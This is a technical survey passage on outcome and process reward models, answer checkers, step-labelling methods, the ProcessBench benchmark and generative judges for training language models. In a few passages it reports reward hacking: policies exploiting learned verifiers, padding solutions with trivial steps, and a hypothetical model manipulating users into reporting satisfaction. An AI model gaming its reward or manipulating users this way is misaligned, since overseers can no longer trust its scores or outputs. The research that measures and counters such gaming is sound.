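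Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, introduced the name "outcome-supervised reward model" (ORM). Their ORM predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after each step instead of each token, but every step still received the label of the final answer. For each problem, they drew 96 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, added up the ORM's probabilities for all solutions with the same final answer, and chose the answer with the largest total. This cut the error rate on GSM8K to 14.8 per cent, from 22.3 per cent when every solution counted equally.

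Lightman and colleagues used a harder dataset, MATH, and models built on GPT-4. They returned to predictions at every token and dropped the next-token training. They trained their ORM on 100 solutions per problem, but it was only slightly better at selecting answers than majority voting, which needs no reward model. On 234 questions from recent exams, the ORM chose a correct answer 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for majority voting. It did better than majority voting on the mathematics competition questions, by 49.1 per cent to 32.8, but worse on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams. Those three exams contributed only 45 to 60 questions each, but the results suggest that an ORM trained on one kind of problem may not help with another.

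Lyu and colleagues used the ORM's output to weight tokens during training rather than to rank answers. A rule or another model classifies the whole solution as correct or incorrect, and a token-level reward model sets how much each token counts when the policy is updated. According to the current version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a token with predicted probability p in a correct solution has a weight of 2p − 1, or zero if that is negative. A token with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.8, and one with p = 0.4 has a weight of zero. In an incorrect solution the weight is 1 − 2p, or zero if that is negative, so the update concentrates on tokens that the reward model associates with failure. The reward model learns these associations from whole-answer labels alone, while the policy is training.

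### Pairwise models, value functions and answer checkers

Writers use the term ORM loosely. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, apply it to any model that scores a complete response, whether it learned from correctness labels, preferences or numerical ratings. Lambert's narrower use keeps apart several things that are easily confused:

| | What it gives | Where its labels come from |
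|---|---|---|
| ORM | The probability that an answer is correct | A correctness label for each sampled answer |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on correctness | A score that ranks answers to the same problem | Pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer |
| Value function | The reward the current policy can expect from this point on | Rewards the policy earns during training |
| Rule-based answer checker | Whether the final answer matches the key | None, but it needs the key for every problem |

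A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss is a Bradley-Terry model, even if each training pair consists of a correct and an incorrect answer. If the generator gets every answer to a problem wrong, this model has no pair to train on for that problem, but an outcome reward model can still learn from the incorrect answers.

The value function is harder to distinguish from an ORM, and Cobbe and colleagues described their token-level verifier as a kind of value function. Both produce a number at every token. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, both estimate the same quantity for the policy that wrote the training solutions. Their estimates diverge once the policy changes. Suppose a policy at first completes 30 per cent of solutions from a certain opening correctly, and after training completes 80 per cent. An ORM trained on the early solutions would still predict about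 0.3 for that opening. Reinforcement learning keeps updating the value function, so its prediction should move towards 0.8. The value function also has a different purpose, which is to help the algorithm work out whether an attempt went better or worse than expected.

Developers often use a rule-based answer checker to label an ORM's training data, so the checker's mistakes become wrong labels. Once trained, the ORM can score answers to new problems that have no answer key.

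### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Suppose the problem is to count the pencils in two packs of two. A solution that reads "2 + 2 = 4, so there are 4 pencils" has the right answer, but it adds where it should multiply. With three packs of two, the same method would give 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 6. The answer checker labels the solution correct, and the training code copies that label to every token, including the plus sign.

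Uesato and colleagues give a real example of a model reaching the correct answer despite a false statement in its reasoning. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly works out that he uses 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubles the number to get 12.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, counts rewarding a correct answer with invalid reasoning as a false positive only if the designer wants valid reasoning. For example, a teacher who shows the solution to a student needs the reasoning to be valid, but someone who only needs the number of masks does not.

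Solutions with correct final answers can often contain wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues had people check such solutions from a policy trained only on final-answer correctness, and 19.8 per cent had at least one wrong step. The figure is uncertain because the raters sometimes disagreed. It would be 7.9 per cent if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7 per cent if one rater were enough.

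An ORM trained on final answers can still learn to favour sound reasoning. For a policy trained on human-written solutions, selecting answers with the ORM lowered the share of correct answers whose solutions contained a wrong step from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent. The ORM's predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the network finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer itself. It can learn to do this from final-answer labels as long as bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. If solutions with a certain mistake reach the right answer 20 per cent of the time and sound ones 80 per cent, the network reduces its loss by giving solutions with the mistake lower scores, even though some of them are labelled correct.

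They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely produces the right number. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so the labels would separate good reasoning from bad less clearly. The labels could fail to separate them at all where the undesirable behaviour itself helps to get a good result, as when a model manipulates a user who then reports being satisfied.

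Lightman and colleagues found that flawed labels make ORMs worse even in mathematics. They trained small ORMs on the same solutions, labelled either by a final-answer checker or by a large reward model trained to judge individual steps. The ORMs trained on the large model's labels were noticeably better at selecting solutions with correct final answers. The researchers attribute this to better labels for solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, though they think such solutions may be unusually common in MATH.

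Incorrect answers cause the opposite problem. If a ten-step solution goes wrong only in the last step, the nine correct steps are also labelled 0. The network must learn from many solutions which steps were wrong. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so another 0 label adds little information. Reward models that judge individual steps address both problems directly but require more detailed labels.

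### Learned answer checkers

Lambert describes ORMs in the narrow sense as a niche subject with limited support in open-source software. Models trained to judge correctness are still used for a related task, deciding whether a final answer means the same as the reference answer. A fixed program often fails at this when the wording varies. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongly rejected answers to ordinary language in either the policy's answer or the reference. It adds a learned verifier to a rule-based one to accept correct answers that the rules have rejected.

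A learned answer checker has an easier task than an ORM because it sees the reference answer and only has to compare. It can still make many mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports errors on 500 MATH problems answered by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model for mathematics:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted |
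|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 52 (10.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Language model | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

In one case, the rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15625. In another, the language model accepted a solution that changed the signs in the sum it was supposed to calculate.

The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, which understates how often the language model accepted incorrect ones. It rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 answers were incorrect. It accepted 168 of these, or at least 40 per cent. *Checking the Checkers* defines the false-positive rate this way, as the share of incorrect answers that earn a reward. Published error rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

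These figures describe one language model judging short mathematical answers, which are well suited to checking by a fixed rule. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that learned verifiers were more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers, and that rules rejected more correct answers as the policies became stronger. During reinforcement learning, however, policies exploited the learned verifiers, and the training reward rose without a matching improvement in the answers. Verifiers that output a score directly were considerably harder to exploit than those that write out a judgement first.

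*From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using rules where they rarely accept incorrect answers or reject correct ones, and combining rules with a learned verifier elsewhere. If the learned verifier sees only the answers that the rules reject, it can accept correct ones that the rules missed, but every incorrect answer it accepts adds a false positive. Developers should therefore measure its false-positive rate on those answers, since an average over all answers would include many that it never has to judge.

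## Process reward models for judging single steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a written solution. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incorrect solution for 0 raised to the power 5^6431564. The first step states that 5^6431564 is a huge positive integer. The second applies the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1 and gets 1, which the third step gives as the final answer. The correct answer is 0, and the error is in the second step, which confuses the base with the exponent. Training data for an outcome reward model (ORM) would label every token of this solution 0, while training data for a PRM would label the first step 1 and the second step 0.

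### Steps, labels and loss

Developers have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to put each step on a new line. Alibaba's Qwen team split solutions at blank lines (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a method that adjusts the length of steps to the model's confidence. Writing the same argument in ten steps instead of five gives the PRM twice as many chances to mark a step as wrong.

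Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and it moves the solution forward. A neutral step is acceptable but makes no progress. All other steps are negative, including those that are unreasonable but not false. The neutral label let the researchers decide later how to treat ambiguous steps.

Researchers also differ in how they treat the steps after a mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first negative step, which kept costs low, and Zhang and colleagues deleted all later steps from their training data. Fan and colleagues told their model to mark a later step 0 if it relies on an earlier wrong one. A PRM trained only on steps up to the first mistake was given no labels for later steps, so its scores for them are hard to interpret.

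The network reads the whole solution and makes a prediction at the last token of each step. All other tokens carry no label. For a solution with K steps, where yᵢ is the label of step i and pᵢ is the predicted probability that the step is correct, Lambert gives the loss as:

loss = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to K

Suppose a PRM gives three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, and only the third is wrong. The loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.36, or 0.69. If the training data instead labeled all three steps wrong because the final answer was wrong, the loss would be 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.36, or 4.27, and training would mostly lower the scores of the two correct steps.

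With three kinds of label, the network predicts a probability for each, and the loss for a step is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Lightman and colleagues had their PRM predict the label as an ordinary token, so they could train it like any language model. They got the best results when they counted neutral steps as positive in scoring solutions. Some developers use labels between 0 and 1 and minimise the squared error. Zheng and colleagues describe PRMs trained on pairs of steps with the loss used for preference reward models.

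### Valid steps and promising steps

A step label can indicate either whether the step is valid, given the problem and the steps before it, or how likely the solution is to reach the correct answer from that point.

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One solution begins "1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6". Both additions are valid, but a language model that continues this way has 97 more to do and may well make a mistake. Another solution states that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 100, but each pair actually adds up to 101. If the next line multiplies 50 by 101 anyway, the solution still reaches the correct answer, 5,050.

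A step's validity depends only on the problem and the text so far, but the chance of then reaching a correct answer also depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong model may recover from a mistake that a weak one would carry through to the end. A network trained to predict that chance is therefore closer to a value function than to a checker of reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Many developers call both kinds of network PRMs, although the labels used in training make them different.

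### Where step labels come from

#### Human annotators

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions to problems from MATH. After removing quality checks and unfinished work, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They released the data as PRM800K. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions. The researchers kept mixing in test questions and removed labellers whose work got worse. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one approach.

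To get more from each label, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest PRM. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the labellers, this strategy made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. The strategy also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers, with only 14.2 per cent of the solutions ending in a correct one, although 73.1 per cent of the steps were correct.

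#### Rollouts

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the annotator with repeated sampling. A language model completes the solution several times from the end of a given step, and a program checks the final answer of each completion, called a rollout, against the answer key. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, made this approach popular. Zhang and colleagues applied it to about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions per problem and eight rollouts per step. A step's "hard" label is 1 if any of its eight rollouts reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its "soft" label is the share of rollouts that succeed.

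The method needs no human labelling, but it uses a lot of computation. If the solutions averaged ten steps, labelling all of them would take between 240 and 320 million rollouts. Zheng and colleagues describe a variant, OmegaPRM, that uses less computation because it searches for the first error by repeatedly dividing the solution instead of testing every step.

Rollouts estimate the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from a step, so using them to label the step's validity causes errors in both directions. If the model reaches the correct answer from a valid step 10 per cent of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and the step gets a label of 0. If the model recovers from an invalid step 10 per cent of the time, that step gets a label of 1 with probability 0.57. *SCAN*, a method for cleaning up rollout labels, starts from the same finding that these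 labels both underestimate and overestimate the correctness of steps. More rollouts would estimate the chance of success more precisely, but they still wouldn't measure validity.

#### Language-model judges

A language model can also read the solution and judge directly whether each step is valid. This requires only one reading of each solution, but the labels include the judge's mistakes. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, labelled 788 steps by hand without looking at the judge's verdicts. In a single reading, Qwen3-32B, an open language model, matched their labels on 76 per cent of these steps.

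Proof-checking software can accurately label steps that can be written in a formal language. Zheng and colleagues cite FOVER, which does this with the programs Z3 and Isabelle.

### Combining step scores

Choosing among solutions requires a single score for each one. Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of solution 1 at 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97, and scores each of the ten steps of solution 2 at 0.93.

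| Rule | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.48 | Solution 1 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.93 | Solution 2 |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.93 | Solution 2 |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.93 | Solution 1 |

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which they define as the probability that every step is correct. The product equals that probability if each score is the chance that a step is valid given that all earlier steps were. If the PRM is calibrated in this sense, a score of 0.93 means a 7 per cent risk of error, and the ten steps of solution 2 are more likely to contain an error than solution 1. But if the PRM gives 0.93 to any sound step, the product penalises solution 2 for its length. With eight steps instead of ten, its product would be 0.56 and it would rank above solution 1.

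The minimum depends only on the weakest step, so length matters less. The mean can hide a fatal error. A solution with nine steps scored at 0.99 and one at 0.05 has a mean of 0.90, which is higher than solution 1's.

A PRM trained on rollout labels needs a different rule for combining step scores. For example, the steps of a correct solution to a hard problem might score 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, because the chance of success rises with each step. The product is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.3, although the finished solution is almost certainly right. Each score already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score selected better answers than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the opposite held for PRMs trained on labels from people or judges. A PRM works much like an ORM when only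 its last score is used.

### Process against outcome supervision

Uesato and colleagues first compared outcome and process supervision in 2022, on the school-level maths problems of GSM8K. According to Lightman and colleagues, the two methods led to similar final performance. One likely reason is that the outcome reward model (ORM) in that study learned a good deal about steps from final answers alone.

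Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 on MATH, with far more step labels. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and measured how often each reward model selected one with a correct final answer. The PRM, trained on PRM800K, did so for 78.2 per cent of the problems, and its lead over the ORM and majority voting grew with the number of solutions per problem.

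On recent exam questions, with 100 solutions each, the PRM was ahead in every subject:

| Exam | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics competitions | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All 234 questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

However, these two reward models had learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, and the PRM's consisted mostly of persuasive wrong solutions. To remove this difference, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three series of small reward models on them. The first series learned from the large PRM's labels for each step, the second from its label for each whole solution, and the third from a check of the final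 answer. At every training set size, the models trained on step labels were best at selecting correct solutions from 500 candidates.

The first two series used the same labeller and solutions, so this is good evidence that the extra detail in step labels helps. Lightman and colleagues suggest that it also explains the earlier result, because a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. They tested only how well the reward models selected answers and did not train a policy with them.

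The advantage does not hold for every pairing of PRM and policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight answers from a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Across seven benchmarks, it selected a correct answer 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 66.2 per cent for majority voting.

### Locating the first error

ProcessBench directly measures whether a PRM can find the first wrong step in a solution, which selection tests do not show. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems from four sources, ranging from GSM8K to the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. The model under test has to name that step or state that there is no error. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error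 and its accuracy on solutions without one.

The harmonic mean gives a low score to a model that does well on only one kind of solution. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's data recognised 95.0 per cent of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, but located the first error in only 4.0 per cent of the wrong ones. The harmonic mean of these two figures, the F1, is 7.7, while their ordinary average is 49.5.

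According to the reward model survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), PRMBench labels each step with error types in three groups: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A language model alters solutions to introduce errors, and people then check the labels. Planting errors lets a benchmark cover types that rarely occur naturally, but a PRM that recognises planted errors may still miss the mistakes a policy makes by itself. Other benchmarks cover logic, science, medicine and code, although most work on PRMs still concerns mathematics.

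#### Why rollout labels fall short

Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare sources of labels. They trained four PRMs and also tested each by selecting the best of eight answers:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
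| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge and the Qwen team's rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between the resulting PRMs comes from the labels. The PRM trained on the judge's labels scored lower on GSM8K (60.9 against 74.0) but much higher on Omni-MATH (36.1 against 19.8). This pattern fits the difference between the two targets, which are success for the rollouts and validity for the judge. Valid steps nearly always lead to the right answer on easy problems, so success is a fair stand-in for validity there, but not on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollouts recognised only 41.3 per cent of the correct solutions as free of errors, compared with 97.1 per cent for the one trained on the judge's labels.

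The human labels gave the highest F1 from the smallest dataset, even on olympiad problems, which PRM800K doesn't contain. That comparison is less controlled because the solutions were different.

If the Math-Shepherd data is left out, the other three datasets rank in almost the reverse order in the last column. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, which became more common as problems got harder. A selection test counts such a solution as a success, so a PRM can lose points by giving it a low score for its faulty reasoning. ProcessBench contains 521 of these solutions. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in an average of 3.8 per cent of them across the four sources, compared with 38.2 per cent for one trained on PRM800K.

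Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agree on where its first error is. About 40 per cent of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They advise developers who have to rely on rollouts to count a step as correct when even one of the eight succeeds, because every stricter threshold they tried gave worse results. They released two PRMs trained on filtered data, which scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

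### Labels without an answer key

Labeling steps with rollouts requires a known answer for every problem. Rahman and colleagues remove that requirement by having a language model judge the solutions. They generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B wrote 16 independent verifications of each solution, marking every step correct or incorrect. A majority vote decided each step's label. For training, they randomly picked one verification whose marks matched the majority on every step.

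Voting raised the judge's agreement with Rahman and colleagues' hand labels from 76 to 89 per cent. A PRM with 14 billion parameters trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the judge verified each solution only once and 66.4 when the judge was given the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues think that seeing the answer leads the judge to accept flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that don't. The difference of 1.1 points is small, but it indicates that an answer key adds little when the judge's verifications are put to a vote.

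A majority vote removes only errors that vary between verifications. If the judge makes the same mistake about a theorem every time, all 16 verifications will contain it.

### Step judgements from outcome labels

Fan and colleagues use no step labels in training. Their method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), starts from a language model that can already discuss a solution. For each solution, the model writes out its reasoning, marks every step 1 or 0, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step marks.

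The model judges each solution several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If six of eight judgements predict the outcome correctly, each of the six gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and each of the other two gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. The update then makes every token of the successful judgements more likely, including their step marks, and every token of the others less likely. The method assumes that checking steps carefully improves predictions of the outcome.

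Fan and colleagues support this with a bound from information theory. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true step labels, Z the written reasoning and R what the model represents internally before it starts writing. H stands for uncertainty in bits, Pₑ for the error rate of the outcome prediction, and H_b(Pₑ) for the uncertainty of an event with that probability. The information that the reasoning adds about the step labels satisfies:

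I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

If the model initially gives the two outcomes equal probability, the first term is 1 bit. If its error rate after reasoning is 10 per cent, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing the validity of every step would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the model could predict most outcomes before reasoning, the first term might be only 0.3 bits, and the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

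The bound does not show that the model will find the right step, so that claim depends on the experiments. Reasoning that stated only "this solution is wrong somewhere" would satisfy the bound, because the outcome itself gives information about the steps.

The experiments used 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, each labeled with its outcome. The table lists the results alongside other ProcessBench scores. The models differ in age, size and base model, so the table compares finished systems rather than training methods.

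| System | Supervision for judging steps | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None (prompt only) | 60.3 |
| SCAN, built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None (prompt only) | 63.8 |
| ScalePRM, 14 billion parameters | Majority vote of a judge | 67.5 |
| TIPS, built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts filtered by a judge | 78.3 |
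| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None (prompt only) | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None (prompt only) | 80.3 |
| TIPS, built on Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcome labels | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None (prompt only) | 87.9 |

Two older methods that derive step scores from outcome labels reached only 45.3 and 41.5 on the same Instruct model, with 197,000 solutions. The gain seems to come from the written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the model output its labels without reasoning first, training improved its F1 by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Better problem-solving does not explain the gain, since training the same model to solve problems left its F1 at 62.8.

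People also checked 60 judgements by the Instruct version. It found the first error in 47 cases and explained it correctly in 38 of those, so its explanation was faulty in about a fifth of the cases where it found the error.

The method works better for some models and tasks than for others. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained, its predictions of the outcome improved quickly, but its F1 peaked early and then fell, probably because the model had learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the mistake. Gains were also smaller on records of agents (language models that use tools over many turns), where the Thinking version's accuracy in locating the first error rose from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. An agent can fail by not taking a necessary action, in which case there may be no invalid step to find.

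### Does finding errors make a better reward?

A high score on ProcessBench shows that a PRM can find the first mistake in solutions generated by a fixed set of models. This ability is directly useful for giving feedback to students, debugging, and removing solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The score is much weaker evidence that the PRM will help to select answers or train a policy.

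A large difference in judging steps can come with only a small difference in selecting answers. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench, about half the score of their process reward model of the same size, yet it selected a correct answer from eight in 68.9 per cent of cases, compared with 69.3 for the process reward model. TIPS raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 24.9 points, but the model's accuracy in selecting the best of eight answers rose only from 72.8 to 73.3 per cent. At least one of the eight was correct in 78.1 per cent of cases, so a larger gain was possible. Fan and colleagues did not train a policy on these judgements.

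Rahman and colleagues trained policies to compare the PRM described above with a version that explains each step before judging it. In both cases, the reward was based on the PRM's final verdict on the solution and did not use the step marks directly. The third policy in the table was trained with a program that checked answers against the key. The right-hand column averages 16 sampled answers per problem, so it is less subject to chance than the middle column, which uses a single answer.

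| Source of reward | ProcessBench F1 | Policy accuracy, one answer | Policy accuracy, average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM without explanations | 67.5 | 44.1% | 40% |
| PRM with explanations | 65.7 | 47.4% | 45% |
| Answer checker | – | 43.9% | 41% |

Training with the PRM that was slightly worse at locating errors produced the better policy on all six benchmarks. A small lead on ProcessBench is therefore a poor reason to choose one PRM over another for training, though two PRMs are too few to show that better error location generally leads to worse policies.

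How step marks are used in training also matters. In another test on three of the benchmarks, Rahman and colleagues kept the positive update only for steps marked correct and the negative update only for steps marked incorrect, which raised accuracy from 41.1 to 44.0 per cent. Adding the share of correct steps to the reward gave the worst result of the four methods they tried, because the policy learned to pad its solutions with trivial steps.

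## Reward models that write a judgement before they score

In Rahman and colleagues' test, the reward model that produced the better policy wrote an explanation of each step before judging it. A generative reward model is a language model that does the same for a whole answer, writing an assessment and then giving a verdict or a grade.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where writing a judgement first helps a model score correctly. In a maths problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each but come with a 20 per cent discount as a bundle. He saves $34, but one solution counts the bundle as $8 and concludes that he saves $42. A conventional reward model, which returns only a number, scored this solution at 0.999 out of 1. The generative model wrote that two services at $10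 cost $20, or $16 after the discount, and gave the solution 0.0015.

### From a written judgement to a number

The input contains the user's prompt, one or more outputs, and instructions for judging them, sometimes with a rubric (a list of criteria). Lambert reprints a prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It instructs the judge to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with A, B or C (for a tie). A pairwise judge picks the better of two outputs, while a pointwise judge gives each output its own score.

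Zhang and colleagues' verifier is pointwise. It ends each judgement with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. That probability depends on the reasoning the model has just written, so they sample K judgements and average:

score = (1/K) Σₖ P("Yes" | problem, solution, judgement k)

If three judgements gave "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score would be their average, 0.4. Zhang and colleagues normally used 32 judgements. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also uses a verifier's confidence as the reward, but its verifier sees a reference answer too.

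A program can also read a grade from the written judgement. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that grades outputs from 1 to 10. Whole-number grades often tie, so the researchers add up the grades from several judgements. For example, two answers might both get 7 on the first judgement, but after four judgements one might have 7, 8, 6 and 8 (a total of 29) and the other 7, 7, 6 and 7 (a total of 27). With 32 judgements, the total can be any whole number from 32 to 320.

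A pairwise verdict doesn't score a single output, so the policy's answer must be compared with another one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used another model to answer every training prompt in advance. The policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer to the prepared one and −1 otherwise.

### Prompted judges and trained ones

A prompted judge is a general language model that follows judging instructions without being trained to judge. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models from Google's Gemma family on written judgements, using ordinary next-token prediction. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a stronger model, wrote the judgements when given a reference solution, and the researchers kept those with the right verdict. The reference solution matters because guessing gives the right verdict half the time, so checking verdicts alone would keep many judgements with poor reasoning.

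On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73 per cent with one attempt. It solved 93.4 per cent when a trained verifier with 9 billion parameters, which wrote out its reasoning before scoring, selected from several attempts. Prompting Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge the solutions worked less well, even with 32 judgements per solution. A verifier trained to answer "Yes" or "No" without writing out its reasoning did about as well as a conventional reward model or slightly better, so most of the gain over conventional reward models came from the written reasoning.

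#### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Later work mostly trains judges by reinforcement learning, which needs labels but no model judgements to imitate. DeepSeek-GRM's training has two stages:

1. Fine-tuning. A language model writes several judgements of outputs whose ranking is known. The researchers discard judgements that disagree with the label, and whole items that the model always judges correctly. They also collect some judgements by revealing the best output in the prompt, although these sometimes skip the reasoning.
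2. Reinforcement learning. The model writes new judgements and earns +1 if the best output gets a strictly higher grade than every other, and −1 otherwise. If there is only one output, its grade has to match the label.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 22,000 pairs of answers made without human labels. For chat prompts, a language model altered the user's request and answered the altered version, which gave a plausible but worse answer to the original request. For mathematics problems, the worse answer had a wrong result. *JURIST* (2026) describes a small model that judges computer code and is rewarded for selecting the correct program.

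Written reasoning helps a judge on some tasks but not others. Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM and on compatible data. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM on human preferences (68.3 to 64.7) and on answers with a checkable result (66.7 to 59.8), but lower on two broader benchmarks (81.7 to 86.0 and 57.9 to 69.0). The survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that generative models usually beat conventional ones with the same base model on reasoning tasks, especially at selecting answers.

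The advantage of training over prompting also depends on how good general models have become. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *LegalRewardBench* that strong general-purpose generative models were the most robust judges on legal questions, while existing fine-tuned reward models transferred less reliably. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 result is therefore no reason to assume that a specialised judge will beat a current general model.

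### Rubrics and who writes them

People can write one rubric for all prompts, as in MT-Bench, but good criteria for a contract differ from those for a poem. DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria, which its developers call principles, for each prompt before it assesses the outputs. Without this step, its average score over four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

The choice of criteria can matter more than having any. Liu and colleagues tested two prompted judges on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench:

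| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Filtered criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

GPT-4o wrote the filtered criteria, and the researchers kept only those that had led to correct grades. The last column shows what good criteria could achieve, but a judge could not filter criteria this way for a new prompt because the filter requires knowing the right answer. On a test of following precise instructions, no set of criteria changed either judge's accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

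DeepSeek-GRM weighs its criteria in the text and gives one grade per output. Because each sampled judgement has its own criteria, a criterion that appears in 20 of 32 judgements influences the total more than one that appears in two. A program can instead add up separate marks. A rubric for a letter of complaint, for example, might give 5 points for naming the refund, 3 for the order number and 2 for politeness. A polite letter that names the refund but omits the order number would get 7 out of 10. This makes the weights visible, but somebody has to choose them, and the policy gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out.

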